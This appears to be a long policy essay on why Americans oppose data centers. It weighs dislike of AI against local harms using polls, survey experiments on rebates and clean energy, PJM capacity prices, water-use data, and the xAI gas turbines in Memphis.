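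Route Fifty's *Data centers are Americans' least favored development, poll finds* (2026) quotes Wride as saying the shift "isn't just a case of people becoming more familiar", because people's view of what data centers do to an area has also changed. In his firm's polls, many more people in July than in January blamed data centers for higher electricity bills, dwindling water supplies and harm to the environment. Kennedy found similar changes in Pew's surveys. Only 4% of adults now think data centers are mostly good for the environment, for energy costs or for the quality of life nearby.

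The simplest salience argument doesn't predict that people would change their minds about water. They could have turned against data centers just by connecting them with a technology they already disliked. The AI reading can explain the new beliefs only by adding that dislike of AI made people more willing to believe the worst about data centers. That is plausible, but the local-harms reading explains the same beliefs without this assumption.

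### People who use AI and people who fear it

In the summer survey, 64% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month opposed a local data center, compared with 60% of light users and 60% of heavy users. Annenberg also found that how much people used AI in the spring did not predict whether they later opposed data centers.

This is weaker evidence than it looks against the view that the opposition is about AI, because people can use AI without approving of it. An accountant may use a chatbot every day because her employer expects it, and still think AI will be a disaster for the country. Among heavy users, 29% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative, compared with 54% of non-users. The two groups do differ in their opinion of AI, but much less than they differ in their use of it.

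Even a strong link between fear of AI and opposition to data centers would produce only a modest gap in opposition between non-users and heavy users of AI. The share of people who expect harm from AI is 25 points higher among non-users. If those people were 40 points more likely than everyone else to oppose a data center, non-users would be about 10 points more opposed than heavy users. Annenberg found a gap of 4 points, but with 253 non-users and 483 heavy users, its margin of error is around 10 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with a strong link or with none.

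Age probably hides part of the gap as well. Heavy users tend to be younger, and younger people are more opposed to data centers, for reasons that may be unrelated to how often they use a chatbot.

In December 2025, Clark and Halsey found a clearer link between using chatbots and supporting data centers, perhaps because their survey described a site for training AI. Opinion was also less settled then. In Annenberg's spring survey, heavy users were still somewhat more likely than non-users to support a data center (26% compared with 18%). By the summer, those figures had fallen to 17% and 11%.

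Public First's August comparison of people who think well of AI with people who think badly of it is still the best published evidence that opinions of AI and data centers are related. It can't show which opinion influenced the other.

The Annenberg surveys could help a great deal in answering this question, because they asked the same people about AI and data centers twice. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* breaks down opinions on regulation by the impact people expected AI to have. Of those who expected a very negative impact, 83% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 43% of those who expected a very positive one. The center breaks down its data center results only by party, age and use of AI. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026), a study of discussions on Reddit, says research on public opinion of data centers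 "remains limited", and the lack of a breakdown by opinion of AI is one of the larger gaps.

Public First found that only the United States has such deep opposition to data centers, and that people in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Indonesia are among the most supportive of building more. People in all those countries can use AI too, so access to AI isn't enough to turn a country against data centers. But Americans may also think worse of AI, and they have seen far more construction, so comparing countries doesn't show whether opinion of AI changed when opinion of data centers did.

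### How many opponents can be pessimists about AI?

Even without the missing breakdown, Annenberg's totals put a limit on how much the two groups can overlap. In the summer, 60.6% of adults opposed a local data center and 39.5% expected AI's effect on the country to be negative. If every one of those pessimists opposed data centers, they would make up 39.5 points of the opposition. The remaining 21 points must come from people who did not expect AI's overall effect to be negative. (The rounded figures, 61% and 39%, give 22.)

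So at least a third of opponents aren't pessimists about AI in this sense. The share is probably higher, because it's unlikely that every pessimist opposes data centers. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 60% of opponents wouldn't expect overall harm from AI. In the spring the same subtraction gave only 7 points, so going by the totals alone, nearly all opponents could have been pessimists.

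This is evidence against the claim that all the opposition comes from people who think AI will be bad for America. But it doesn't show that a third of opponents are indifferent to AI, because about 35% of all respondents expected AI to do equal amounts of good and harm, and some of them could be very worried about the harm. In the same survey, 58% expected AI to have a negative effect on jobs. If we count those people as having a grievance against AI, the minimum falls from 21 points to fewer than 3. If we use the 69% who expected AI to damage privacy and data security, it falls to zero.

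Polls also find more pessimists when they ask more directly about harm or leave out a middle answer. In March, a Quinnipiac poll reported in The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026) found that more than half of Americans expected harm from AI. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. About two-thirds of respondents opposed new data centers in the country, so by the same calculation, at least roughly 10% opposed them without calling AI bad for society.

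People can oppose a data center because of AI without expecting harm from AI. Half of Americans think AI is good for them personally, according to ABC News, but some of them may still think it isn't worth a row of gas turbines at the edge of town.

### Age and party

Younger people are the most opposed to data centers, though they are usually quicker to accept new technology. In Heatmap's May poll, 83% of adults aged 18 to 34 opposed a data center near their home, according to Futurism. In the Annenberg survey that summer, opposition was 70% among people under 30 and 57% among those 65 and older. The size of the gap is uncertain, since Gallup found no meaningful difference by age in March.

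Young people are also more pessimistic about AI. ABC News found that 65% of people under 30 think it is bad for society, compared with 53% of people 40 and older. Meyer reports that men over 65 were the only group in Heatmap's May poll that was outright optimistic about AI's effect on their own lives.

This pattern supports the view that the opposition is about AI, because many of the usual local complaints should matter more to older people, who are more likely to own a house whose value could fall and to pay the electricity bill. But young people are also more worried about the environment. In Annenberg's summer survey, 67% of those under 30 expected AI to be bad for environmental protection, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. That 32-point gap is nearly twice the gap between the same age groups in general expectations of AI, so a young opponent could be thinking mainly about water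 and emissions.

In most of these polls, majorities in both parties oppose local data centers, with Democrats more opposed. *America's data center backlash is bipartisan* (Teirstein and Yoder, 2026) cites Gallup figures showing 75% of Democrats and 63% of Republicans opposed. In Heatmap's August poll, opposition exceeded support by 75 points among Democrats, 65 among independents and 43 among Republicans.

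Some evidence suggests that the parties are moving apart on data centers. *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (Long and Blaeser, 2026) reports that opposition grew much faster among Democrats than among Republicans in the six months to July. By then, 53% of Kamala Harris voters opposed a data center within three miles of their home, compared with 33% of Donald Trump voters, according to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers, though popularity is low* (2026).

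In the Annenberg surveys, by contrast, the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed from 18 points in the spring to 15 in the summer because Republicans moved slightly more. The polls may differ by chance or because POLITICO's question specifies a distance and Annenberg's doesn't. Either way, Republicans have turned against data centers while a Republican president promoted them. Caulfield suggested that data centers became so unpopular because voters had no party line to follow. Trump's support has given Republicans one, but so far it hasn't reversed their opinion.

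The 15-point gap between the parties on data centers is closer to their gap on AI's environmental effects than to their gap on AI as a whole. Democrats were 21 points more likely than Republicans to expect AI to hurt the environment, but only 5 points more likely to expect its overall effect to be negative.

### Distance

Opposition to data centers no longer looks much like simple NIMBYism. The Pew Research Center found in April that living near an existing or planned data center has little effect on what people think of them, according to Axios. People who live near one and people who don't also tend to hold similar views about their effects on the environment, energy costs and jobs.

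The best-known statistic on this subject is weaker evidence than it appears. Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*, writes that only 8% of opponents live near a data center, but the Milltown poll measured only how many knew of one nearby. The share was also 8% among all voters in the poll, so opponents were no less likely than voters overall to know of one. Bove also cites a Pew estimate that 38% of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so most people who live near one apparently don't realize it.

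Imagined distance matters more than actual distance, as three surveys by Change Research show.

| Opposed to building data centers | March 2025 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the United States | 14% | 42% | 53% |
| In the local area | 26% | 52% | 65% |
| On property near home | 40% | 64% | 73–74% |

In every survey, opposition was higher the closer the project was to home. But the difference between the top and bottom rows shrank from 26 points in March 2025 to about 20 in April 2026. If everyone who opposes data centers nationally would also oppose one near home, then strict NIMBYs, who object only to a nearby data center, fell from about two-thirds of nearby opponents in the first survey to a little over a quarter a year later. Nearly all of the growth in opposition to nearby data centers came from people who don't want them built anywhere in the country.

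Miquel Vila, the lead analyst at Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, believes these people see data centers as "the embodiment of AI". He told Bove that "what they oppose is AI", and that they consider stopping the buildings a way to stop the technology. Some people do think that way, but others can oppose distant data centers without disliking AI. A data center can affect electricity prices across a whole region, so a family 100 miles away may worry about bills as much as a family next door. Others may oppose data centers nationally because they think the buildings waste water or expect big companies to take advantage of some other town.

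The lack of a difference between neighbors and everyone else is also hard to interpret. Some neighbors may have found the building quieter than they feared and others louder, so their changes in opinion could cancel out. The opinions of people who have lived for ten years near an ordinary data center in a business park also don't tell us much about how people react to one that uses as much power as a city. National surveys of one or two thousand people include hardly anyone who lives beside a site of that size.

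## Do information, money or cleaner power change people's minds?

Pollsters can also tell people that a data center will reuse its water, lower local taxes or run on solar power, and see whether support rises. Support should rise a lot if the opposition is about local harms, but hardly change if it is about AI, because the data center would still run the same models.

People may reject an offer because they don't believe it, so a failed offer doesn't rule out local harms as the reason for their opposition. In the experiment Cole describes, people trusted data center developers least. Pollsters can partly avoid this problem by asking people to suppose the harm is gone. A company at a public hearing has to convince people that it will remove the harm, so these polls probably overstate how many people a real promise would win over.

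Payments are also hard to interpret because enough money can outweigh almost any objection. Carol might accept $50,000 for the risk to her well, but she might also accept it for living beside a technology she blames for her son's lost job. The amount she accepts is better evidence of how strongly she objects than of why.

### What the 31-point shift measured

The water-recycling survey that Masley once relied on came from the Rainey Center, a think tank. For *Data Centers* (2026), it surveyed 1,010 registered voters online in May. They read that modern data centers recycle water much as car washes do, and that many fill their cooling systems once and reuse the water for up to ten years. The next question was "Does knowing this information change your view of data centers?" 37% said they were more supportive and 6% less supportive. The Rainey Center subtracted the second figure from the first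 and wrote that support "swings by a net +31 points".

This isn't a change in support, as an invented example shows. Suppose that 30 of 100 voters support data centers, 50 oppose them and 20 are unsure. After reading about the water, 37 say they are more supportive, but 24 of those already supported data centers. The other 13 are 9 opponents and 4 unsure voters. Another 6 opponents say they are less supportive.

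The 24 supporters already favored data centers, and the 9 opponents have only moved from strongly to somewhat opposed, so only the 4 unsure voters are new supporters. Support has risen from 30 to 34 and opposition is still 50. Net support has therefore improved by 4 points, although the Rainey Center's method would give an improvement of 31. With different invented numbers, the same answers could be consistent with support rising by as much as 37 points or falling slightly.

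The reader who pointed out the mistake to Masley also suspected that some people say an argument has moved them because they think the pollster wants that answer. The survey's other results fit that suspicion. The Rainey Center tried eight other arguments for data centers, and all of them scored between +24 and +37. The claim that AI can keep prices low by making companies more efficient scored +33. Taken at face value, that would mean a sentence about inflation raises support for data centers as much as solving their water problem would.

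The Rainey Center did ask voters twice whether they were more concerned about the risks of AI or more excited about the opportunity, once before and once after a series of questions about AI and jobs. The series included three counterarguments to the fear that AI will destroy jobs, such as the point that most of today's jobs didn't exist in 1940. The share who were more concerned went from 57% to 59%. The question was about AI rather than data centers, but the result shows that persuasion can look much less impressive when a pollster measures the same opinion before and after.

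A better test would also give some people a different message or none at all, because answers can shift just from being asked again. The National Security Institute at the University of Virginia did this in a study of which investments the public would want from data center companies. It randomly assigned people to four conditions and asked their opinions before and after, so any difference in how much the groups changed could be attributed to what each was told.

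### Why arguments may persuade so few people

On Cremieux's evidence, arguments persuade only a few percent of people, close to the 4 points in the invented example. If arguments moved 5% of all voters from opposition to support, opposition in Heatmap's August poll would fall only from 75% to 70%.

Small effects like this count against the local-harms reading, but they have several possible explanations. People may not have believed the argument, or they may have believed it but had another objection, such as noise or AI. A few sentences may also have been too little to undo two years of alarming news.

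Researchers could separate these explanations by also asking people, after the message, how much water they expect the data center to use. If people expected it to use much less but were just as opposed, water was probably not their main reason. If they still expected it to drain the aquifer, the message hadn't changed their beliefs about water, so the study couldn't show whether those beliefs were behind their opposition.

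Voters' reactions to the Ratepayer Protection Pledge suggest that disbelief in developers' promises is a large part of the problem. On March 4, 2026, several major developers signed the pledge with the White House, promising to pay the full cost of the new power generation they need. In the Rainey Center's survey, 56% of voters supported the pledge and 14% opposed it. But only 15% thought a voluntary promise was enough, while 61% wanted Congress to make it binding.

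We would expect this from people who care about their bills and don't trust the companies, so it supports both the local-harms and distrust readings. The pledge produced a smaller "net shift" (+22) than the message about water, even though electricity bills are one of the most common worries. Voters may have doubted that companies would keep the pledge. The Rainey Center also introduced it as President Trump's, which probably made it less appealing to Democrats.

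Some supporters of data center construction have concluded that correcting false claims is the wrong approach. *How to Rebrand Data Centers* argues that repeating a claim to debunk it reinforces it, and that debunking would at best convince the public that data centers are "not quite as bad as people say". It recommends giving residents visible benefits, such as a local tax cut when officials approve a project.

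### What it would cost to buy support

In June, University of Virginia researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults. They asked the 2,642 who opposed a local data center or had no opinion to imagine a tech company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident. The researchers then asked how large the rebate would have to be before these respondents would be "willing to say" that they supported the data center.

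The median answer was $10,000, and 22% said they would need more than $1 million. If people meant what they said, a $10,000 rebate would win over about half of the non-supporters and raise total support from less than 20% to nearly 60%. The university estimates that paying it to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million, which is a lot for a county but only 2.4% of the cost of a $10 billion project.

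About 18% of all adults would refuse $1 million, while 45% of adults in the same survey were strongly opposed. If the 22% includes everyone who would refuse any amount, more than half of the strong opponents named a price of $1 million or less. Strong opposition may therefore be less firm than it looks when people are thinking only about the drawbacks.

The median price was $10,000 for people with household incomes below $75,000, $25,000 for those between $75,000 and $150,000, and $50,000 for those above that. A payment of $10,000 makes less difference to someone who earns $200,000, so the higher prices don't necessarily mean that richer people dislike data centers more.

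A much smaller benefit seemed to work almost as well in a poll by David Shor, a Democratic pollster. Revolving Door Project's *Support for Data Centers in Shor Supply* (2026) reports the results, which he released in January. At first, 31% of voters supported new AI data centers in their community and 44% opposed them. When Shor asked them to suppose that construction would lower property taxes by 10%, support rose to 59% and opposition fell to 18%. Unlike the Rainey Center, Shor measured support before and after mentioning the tax cut, so his poll shows an actual rise in net support, of 54 points.

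Shor's offer is worth $300 a year to a household that pays $3,000 a year in property tax. At that rate, it would take 33 years to reach the $10,000 that the median non-supporter wanted in the Virginia survey. Opinion worsened between January and June, but the way the questions were asked probably explains more of the difference. People have a reason to start with a high figure when they are negotiating, but little reason to turn down a tax cut with no conditions.

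Shor's result is hard to reconcile with the idea that most opponents fear AI too much to tolerate a data center. The question mentioned AI both times, and the tax cut would not make AI safer or less common. But people who still object to AI may accept the money because they expect the data center to be built anyway. Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution* (2026) reports a poll from the following weeks in which 55% of voters agreed that data centers would be built regardless of what local communities wanted.

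Actual tax cuts may also be less persuasive than hypothetical ones. Loudoun County, Virginia, gets about half of its tax revenue from data centers, according to *How to Rebrand Data Centers*, and the county credits them for its relatively low property taxes. Its tax rate fell by about 30% between 2016 and 2025, although homeowners' bills may have fallen by less or risen if their houses gained value. The Spokesman-Review reports that in 2023, 69% of Virginia voters were comfortable with a new data center in their community, and that opinion has since turned against data centers statewide. But most Virginians don't live in Loudoun, so they have seen the construction without getting the tax cuts.

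The January POLITICO poll tested a cost instead of a benefit. Plautz and Marshall report that support for a local data center halved when people imagined their monthly energy bills rising by $10. At $25, 48% of those originally open to supporting one said they would oppose it, and at $50, almost 60% did.

A higher bill is thus enough to turn many supporters into opponents. This doesn't show that existing opponents object because of their bills, or that a guarantee about bills would win them over. One person might drop her support for data centers over an extra $25 a month, while her neighbor would oppose them even if they added nothing to his bill.

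### Data centers that run on clean energy

The power source makes a large difference in polls. Blue Rose Research surveyed 5,428 people online between January 30 and February 3 for Climate Power, a group that campaigns for clean energy. The survey asked about an AI data center near the respondent's community that ran mainly on either clean sources like wind or solar, or fossil fuels like coal or natural gas. With clean energy, 53% supported it and 28% opposed it, compared with 31% and 47% with fossil fuels. The table uses the breakdown in Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026).

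| Group | Net support, clean energy | Net support, fossil fuels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | +25 | −16 | 41 points |
| Harris voters | +31 | −39 | 70 points |
| Swing voters | +24 | −11 | 35 points |
| Trump voters | +19 | +7 | 12 points |

This is some of the best evidence against a strict version of the AI reading. Both data centers run AI, and the question names AI in both cases, yet net support differs by 41 points. A tendency to give pollsters agreeable answers can't explain the gap, because it should raise support for both.

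But people may partly have been answering about energy rather than data centers. Harris voters reacted almost six times as strongly to the power source as Trump voters did, which is about what we would expect if people were giving their party's view of coal and solar. In ITIF's August poll, a solar farm on its own also had net support of +25. The match is a coincidence, since the polls were six months apart, but some people who supported a solar-powered data center may just have liked the solar panels.

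Clean energy also brings in companies that people trust. Blue Rose Research asked people which of two institutions they trusted more to protect communities from the effects of data centers. Renewable energy companies won 65% of their match-ups and big tech companies 26%, the lowest figure for any institution. A data center that runs on wind power may therefore seem to have a more trustworthy partner, so distrust could also explain some of the 41 points.

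Climate Power commissioned a second poll in April from another firm, Global Strategy Group. *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), published in June, reports that 35% of 1,003 registered voters supported a data center in their community and 44% opposed one, a net support of −9. Net support was 40 points higher, at +31, if the data center would run on clean energy instead of fossil fuels. It was +39 if the power came from new wind and solar, −18 if it came from new diesel or gas generators beside the data center, and −21 if it came from new coal plants.

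This poll also included a data center with no stated power source. Compared with that baseline, clean energy raised net support by 40 points, while coal lowered it by only 12. Many people probably already picture a data center that runs on fossil fuels, or one that is about as bad in other ways.

Clean energy made people more optimistic about other effects too. The share who thought a data center would help their utility bills or leave them unchanged rose from 35% to 53%. People may have reasoned that wind and solar are cheap. They may also have formed a better overall impression and applied it to every question, as many people in Pew's surveys seem to have done with a worse one. Clean energy would do little about noise or the loss of farmland, and it wouldn't fix Carol's well. Yet the poll suggests that many people who oppose data centers would accept one that ran on clean energy, even if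 it had all of those problems.

Clean energy also greatly increased support in rural places that had already fought over data centers. Global Strategy Group's *Data Center Survey Analysis* (2026) includes 272 rural voters in counties where residents had organized against a project or officials had canceled or restricted one. Only 26% supported a data center in their community, and 55% opposed one. A majority supported one that ran on clean energy, though these voters were still less favorable than voters overall. They know more about the dispute than most people who answer national polls and are more like the people a developer would need to persuade.

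Climate Power had an interest in these results. The June memo calls them an opportunity to push for data centers that run on wind and solar, and it recommends messages criticizing Trump and Republicans in Congress. That interest probably influenced the choice of questions, though it doesn't make the numbers false. "Clean energy instead of fossil fuels" sounds like an improvement with no drawbacks. A question that mentioned thousands of acres of solar panels, or gas generators for windless nights, might have drawn less support.

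The Rainey Center asked voters which power source they would most prefer if a company had to generate its own electricity for a data center near their community. Solar with batteries came first with 25%, followed by a mix of sources with 22%, wind with 11%, natural gas with 9% and nuclear with 6%. Solar is therefore popular in a poll that Climate Power didn't pay for, but this question can't show whether solar would persuade anyone to accept the data center.

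Initial opposition to a local data center was also unusually low in Global Strategy Group's April poll, at 44%, compared with 65% in Change Research's poll that month. By August, opposition exceeded support by 60 points in Heatmap's poll. Even if clean energy still improved net support by 40 points, opposition would exceed support by 20 points.

### Changing several features at once

A conjoint experiment can show how people would weigh a lower bill against a cleaner power source or a more trusted owner, which none of these polls does. Researchers describe imaginary projects whose features vary at random, and people choose between them or rate them. Because each feature appears in many combinations, the researchers can estimate how much it raises or lowers support.

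*How Sovereign Control, Decarbonization, and Energy Costs Shape Public Support* reports a conjoint experiment on data centers in Germany. It also reports a vignette experiment, in which people read short descriptions that differ in some chosen way. The vignette experiment tested whether Germans would support more data centers if they were reminded of digital sovereignty, the idea that a country should control its own computing and data. The reminder raised support only marginally.

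The features of the data center mattered much more. Support depended on carbon emissions, local environmental and economic effects, and especially who would operate the building. Germans strongly preferred German or European operators to American or Chinese ones. This effect was large even compared with that of a substantial rise in electricity prices or a change in the energy source.

The results partly support both the local-harms and distrust readings. People cared about the harms, but they also cared a great deal about who was in charge, even though the owner's nationality doesn't change how much water a data center's cooling system uses. The reminder's small effect also fits Cremieux's point that arguments alone do little.

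These results are not a reliable guide to the size of the effects in the United States. Amazon is an American company, so a German who prefers a local operator may be worried about the US government rather than big tech. An American version of the study could compare Amazon with a little-known developer and a city-owned utility, and vary the electricity price and whether the building runs AI or stores bank records, while keeping the building's size fixed. This would test all three readings on the same people.

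## Are the complaints about bills, water, pollution and taxes true?

Cremieux defends data centers as clean buildings that pay taxes, and AI investors made a fuller version of the same case in the summer of 2026. Axios' *Let data reign* (2026) reports their argument that new sites can recycle their water and that their property taxes may be worth more than their tax breaks. The investors also argue that construction keeps electricians and welders in work, and that special electricity rates can make data centers pay for the power plants they need. A writer at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls most of the alarm about water and electricity "nonsense".

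A complaint can be wrong about the country and right about one county. Much of the argument over data centers mixes up the two.

### How a data center changes its neighbors' bills

A utility's fuel costs rise with every kilowatt-hour it sells, but the cost of its poles, power lines and existing plants stays about the same however much electricity people use. Customers pay for both, so the price of a kilowatt-hour depends partly on how many kilowatt-hours the utility spreads its fixed costs over.

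A hypothetical utility sells 1 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Its fixed costs are $100 million, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, and fuel costs another 4 cents, so customers pay 14 cents. Then a data center opens and uses another 250 million kilowatt-hours a year. If the existing plants and lines can supply it, the $100 million is spread over 1.25 billion kilowatt-hours, or 8 cents each, and everyone's price falls to 12 cents.

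Suppose instead that the utility has to build new lines and a power plant, which cost another $50 million a year. Fixed costs rise to $150 million a year, or 12 cents per kilowatt-hour, and everyone pays 16 cents. The neighbors pay less than before only if the new equipment costs less than $25 million a year, or if regulators make the data center pay more than the average rate.

Bills can rise even when a data center pays for all its own equipment. In much of the country, utilities buy electricity in wholesale markets, where the most expensive plant needed at a given moment sets the price for every buyer. Beer, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates*, compare this to a housing market in which demand outpaces supply. If the data center pushes the wholesale price from 4 to 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, households pay 2 cents more for each kilowatt-hour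 they would have bought anyway. High prices should attract new power plants, which would bring prices back down, but a plant takes years to build.

### Bills through 2024

Until 2024, data centers seem to have lowered electricity rates slightly nationally. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, estimate that a 10% increase in a state's data center capacity reduced residential electricity prices by about 0.4%. Between 2019 and 2024, capacity grew by 160% in the average customer's state, which by this estimate made that customer's rates about 6% lower than they would have been otherwise.

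Simply comparing states couldn't show this, because developers look for places where they expect electricity to stay cheap. The researchers instead used the length of interstate highway that the federal government planned for each state in 1947, because they needed a factor that influenced where data centers went but was unrelated to electricity prices.

This method works only if the highway plan has no other connection to electricity prices. The researchers adjust for population and the size of the economy, but states with a lot of highway per person are usually large and thinly settled, and some of them have cheap wind power. The statistical link between highways and data centers is also fairly weak. A test designed for weak links still ruled out that data centers had raised prices, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the 6% estimate.

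Two of the three researchers work for the Electric Power Research Institute, which gets much of its money from utilities, and utilities benefit from selling more electricity. The researchers do warn that a supply shortage could reverse the effect.

Beer and colleagues at the consultancy E3 reviewed 11 studies and found no evidence that other customers had subsidized data centers in the past. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, paid for the review and saw it before publication. A Georgia Tech working paper covered in the review did find a small average increase in rates in some counties after their first data center arrived.

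"No evidence" of a subsidy also doesn't mean there is none. Ari Peskoe, who directs Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, told PolitiFact that utilities and state commissions shield the rates data centers pay from public review. If outsiders can't see the rates, they will have trouble finding a subsidy.

Masley concludes in *Data centers & electricity* that data centers hadn't raised the average American household's bill as of 2025. Much of the recent increase in electricity prices came too early for AI to explain it. The national average price rose 21% in the two years before ChatGPT came out, according to Heatmap's *Americans Now Blame Data Centers for Their Rising Power Bills*. But a national average can hide a large increase in one region.

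### Bills since 2025

The most relevant region is the territory of PJM, the country's largest grid operator, which covers all or part of 13 states and the District of Columbia. Utilities there buy electricity and also pay power plants to promise to be available when demand peaks. PJM sets the price of these promises, called capacity, at auction. The table uses figures from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

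| Year of delivery | Price per megawatt per day | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | $34.13 | $2.2 billion |
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion |

The price rose more than ninefold for the year that began in June 2025. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $9.3 billion of that year's cost to existing and expected data centers (McCullough, 2026, *How much have data centers increased electricity prices?*). Beer and colleagues, who are consultants for the industry, attribute about half of the increase to growth in demand, mostly from data centers, and the rest to new market rules and plant closures.

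Across the last four auctions, the monitor attributes $29.4 billion, or 46% of the cost, to data centers, BTW Media reports. Energy Central's *Data centers were 40% of PJM capacity costs in last auction* attributes $6.2 billion of the 2027–28 cost to data centers that were still unbuilt at the time. PJM has to secure capacity for the demand it forecasts, so households start paying before a data center opens, and they pay even if the developer later cancels.

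The price has leveled off only because PJM agreed to a cap with the governor of Pennsylvania. The monitor estimates that the cap saved $13.1 billion in its first two auctions, according to the trade publication Utility Dive. In July 2026, PJM paid the capped price and still fell 6,831 megawatts short of its target. New plants and upgrades to old ones supplied only 525 megawatts. PJM blamed a similar shortfall in the previous auction on supply-chain problems and an "unprecedented surge in data center load".

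These totals overstate what customers pay, because some utilities own their plants or buy capacity under private contracts, but they still allow a rough estimate. PJM serves about 67 million people, and households use a little over a third of the electricity. If households paid that share of the $9.3 billion, it would cost about $50 a year per person, or around $10 a month for a family of two or three. An increase of that size halved support for a local data center in the January POLITICO poll.

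Connecting data centers to the grid also costs money. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an environmental advocacy group, counted 130 connection projects in seven PJM states and put their total cost at about $4.3 billion, with the largest share in Virginia. Utilities recover this cost from all their customers over several decades. Data centers also pay transmission charges, so the $4.3 billion is an upper limit on how much of the cost households could bear.

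All of this is consistent with the findings of Watten and colleagues, whose data stop in 2024. The effect they found depends on a grid that has spare capacity or can add more cheaply, and PJM has run short of capacity. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) reports both that demand growth has coincided with lower prices nationally and that proposed data centers have already raised prices in PJM.

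The Trump administration's claim about electric bills was too simple. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said in February that "no one's electric bill has gone up because of a data center" (Plautz and Marshall, 2026, *What AI data centers do — and don't do — to electricity prices*). By then, customers in PJM had been paying the higher capacity price for eight months.

Texas households may be the next to see higher electricity bills. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen if companies built all 371 data center projects announced in the state, which would need 38.9 gigawatts by 2030. In a representative case, household electricity would cost 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour, or $16.40 a month for a home that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours. About two-thirds of the increase would come from higher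 wholesale prices and the rest from transmission charges. New gas plants near the data centers would reduce the increase to 0.92 cents. Developers often announce projects they never build, so the real increase could be much smaller.

### What the pledge can and can't do

The Ratepayer Protection Pledge, which seven large technology companies signed in March 2026, addresses part of this problem. In the invented example, a company that kept the pledge would pay the extra $50 million for the new plant and lines, so its neighbors would not have to.

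Electricity would still be scarce. Even if a company promises to pay for a power plant, its data center competes with everyone else for existing electricity until the plant opens. The pledge is also voluntary and doesn't cover developers who didn't sign.

State regulators have more power to enforce payment. Beer and colleagues count at least 38 special tariffs for very large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. They typically include a minimum monthly payment, a long contract and a fee for leaving early, so that other customers don't have to pay for a power line to an empty building. Georgia's regulators have strengthened their contract terms and minimum bills. The tariffs are so new that nobody knows how well they will work.

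### Where the 267% came from

In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that wholesale electricity prices near some data centers were as much as 267% higher than five years earlier. McCullough, who checked the claim for PolitiFact, explains that Bloomberg compared prices at individual points on the grid in April 2020 and April 2025. Wholesale prices were unusually low in April 2020 because the first pandemic lockdowns had cut demand.

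CBS News and Fortune then described the figure as an increase in consumers' bills. Senator Elizabeth Warren used it in a letter to technology companies in December, and in June 2026 she wrote on X that people living near a large data center had seen their bills go up "by as much as 267%". Her office cited the CBS and Fortune stories when McCullough asked about the claim, which he rated "Mostly False".

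Higher supply costs could hardly have raised a household's bill by 267%. Supply makes up about 30% to 50% of the bill, and the rest pays for things like local wires and taxes. Even if the entire supply cost had risen by 267%, the bill would have gone up by 80% to 134%.

Residential electricity prices did rise by 42% nationally in five years, and by 74% in Maryland and 94% in Washington, D.C., both on the PJM grid. But they also rose by 73% in Maine, which has few data centers and is on a different grid. So a Maryland resident who blames data centers for part of her higher bill is probably right, even if she got the idea from a false statistic.

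### Water

American data centers used about 17 billion gallons of water for cooling in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. The country takes roughly 320 billion gallons from rivers, lakes and wells every day, so a year of data center cooling equals a little over an hour of national use. The power plants that supply data centers used about 12 times as much water. Cooling and power generation together made up about 0.2% of national use. Data centers have grown quickly since then, but their water use would have to reach about five times its 2023 level to make up 1%.

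Some popular estimates of AI's water use are far too high. In an interview for the Carnegie Endowment, Masley discusses a bestselling book that overestimated it by a factor of 1,000. Clark and colleagues also think misleading early reporting may have exaggerated people's fears about water.

National totals don't show the effect on a particular town, though. The 11.5 million gallons that the Microsoft site in Iowa used in one month is about what 1,300 average homes use. A large city could easily supply that much, but a small town might have to pay for a new well or treatment plant. Cooling also needs the most water on the hottest days, when demand from everyone else is highest too.

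The New York Times story about taps running dry comes from Newton County, Georgia, where a Meta data center uses about a tenth of the county's water. That is a real local burden, but the couple with the dry taps blamed construction next door for filling their well with sediment. Meta denied responsibility. The most famous water story about a data center is therefore mostly about construction work that a warehouse or a housing estate would also require.

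Data centers that reuse their cooling water usually remove the heat with fans and chillers that use more electricity, so saving water can add to electricity bills. Energy Central notes that even modest water use can be contentious in dry regions. Clark and colleagues report that Amazon's Project Blue and Google's Project Flo were cancelled specifically because of their water use.

Whether Carol's fear for her well is reasonable depends on where the data center planned to get its water, which she could look up. Pumping groundwater might lower the water table under her farm, but cooling with treated river water bought from the city wouldn't affect her aquifer.

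### Air and noise

A data center that runs on grid electricity produces little pollution on site. The main exception is its diesel generators, which run during outages and tests. Many of these data centers can fairly be called clean, at least for the people next door. The same isn't true when a developer can't get a grid connection quickly enough and burns gas on site instead.

Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data center in Memphis in 2024, in a former Electrolux factory near the mostly Black neighborhood of Boxtown. Cardoso Llach's *The Mississippi Colossus* describes Boxtown as having a long history of resistance. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center counted 35 gas turbines in aerial photographs of the site. xAI didn't have an air permit for any of them, and it argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. The turbines release nitrogen oxides, which help form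 smog, and Memphis already had a smog problem.

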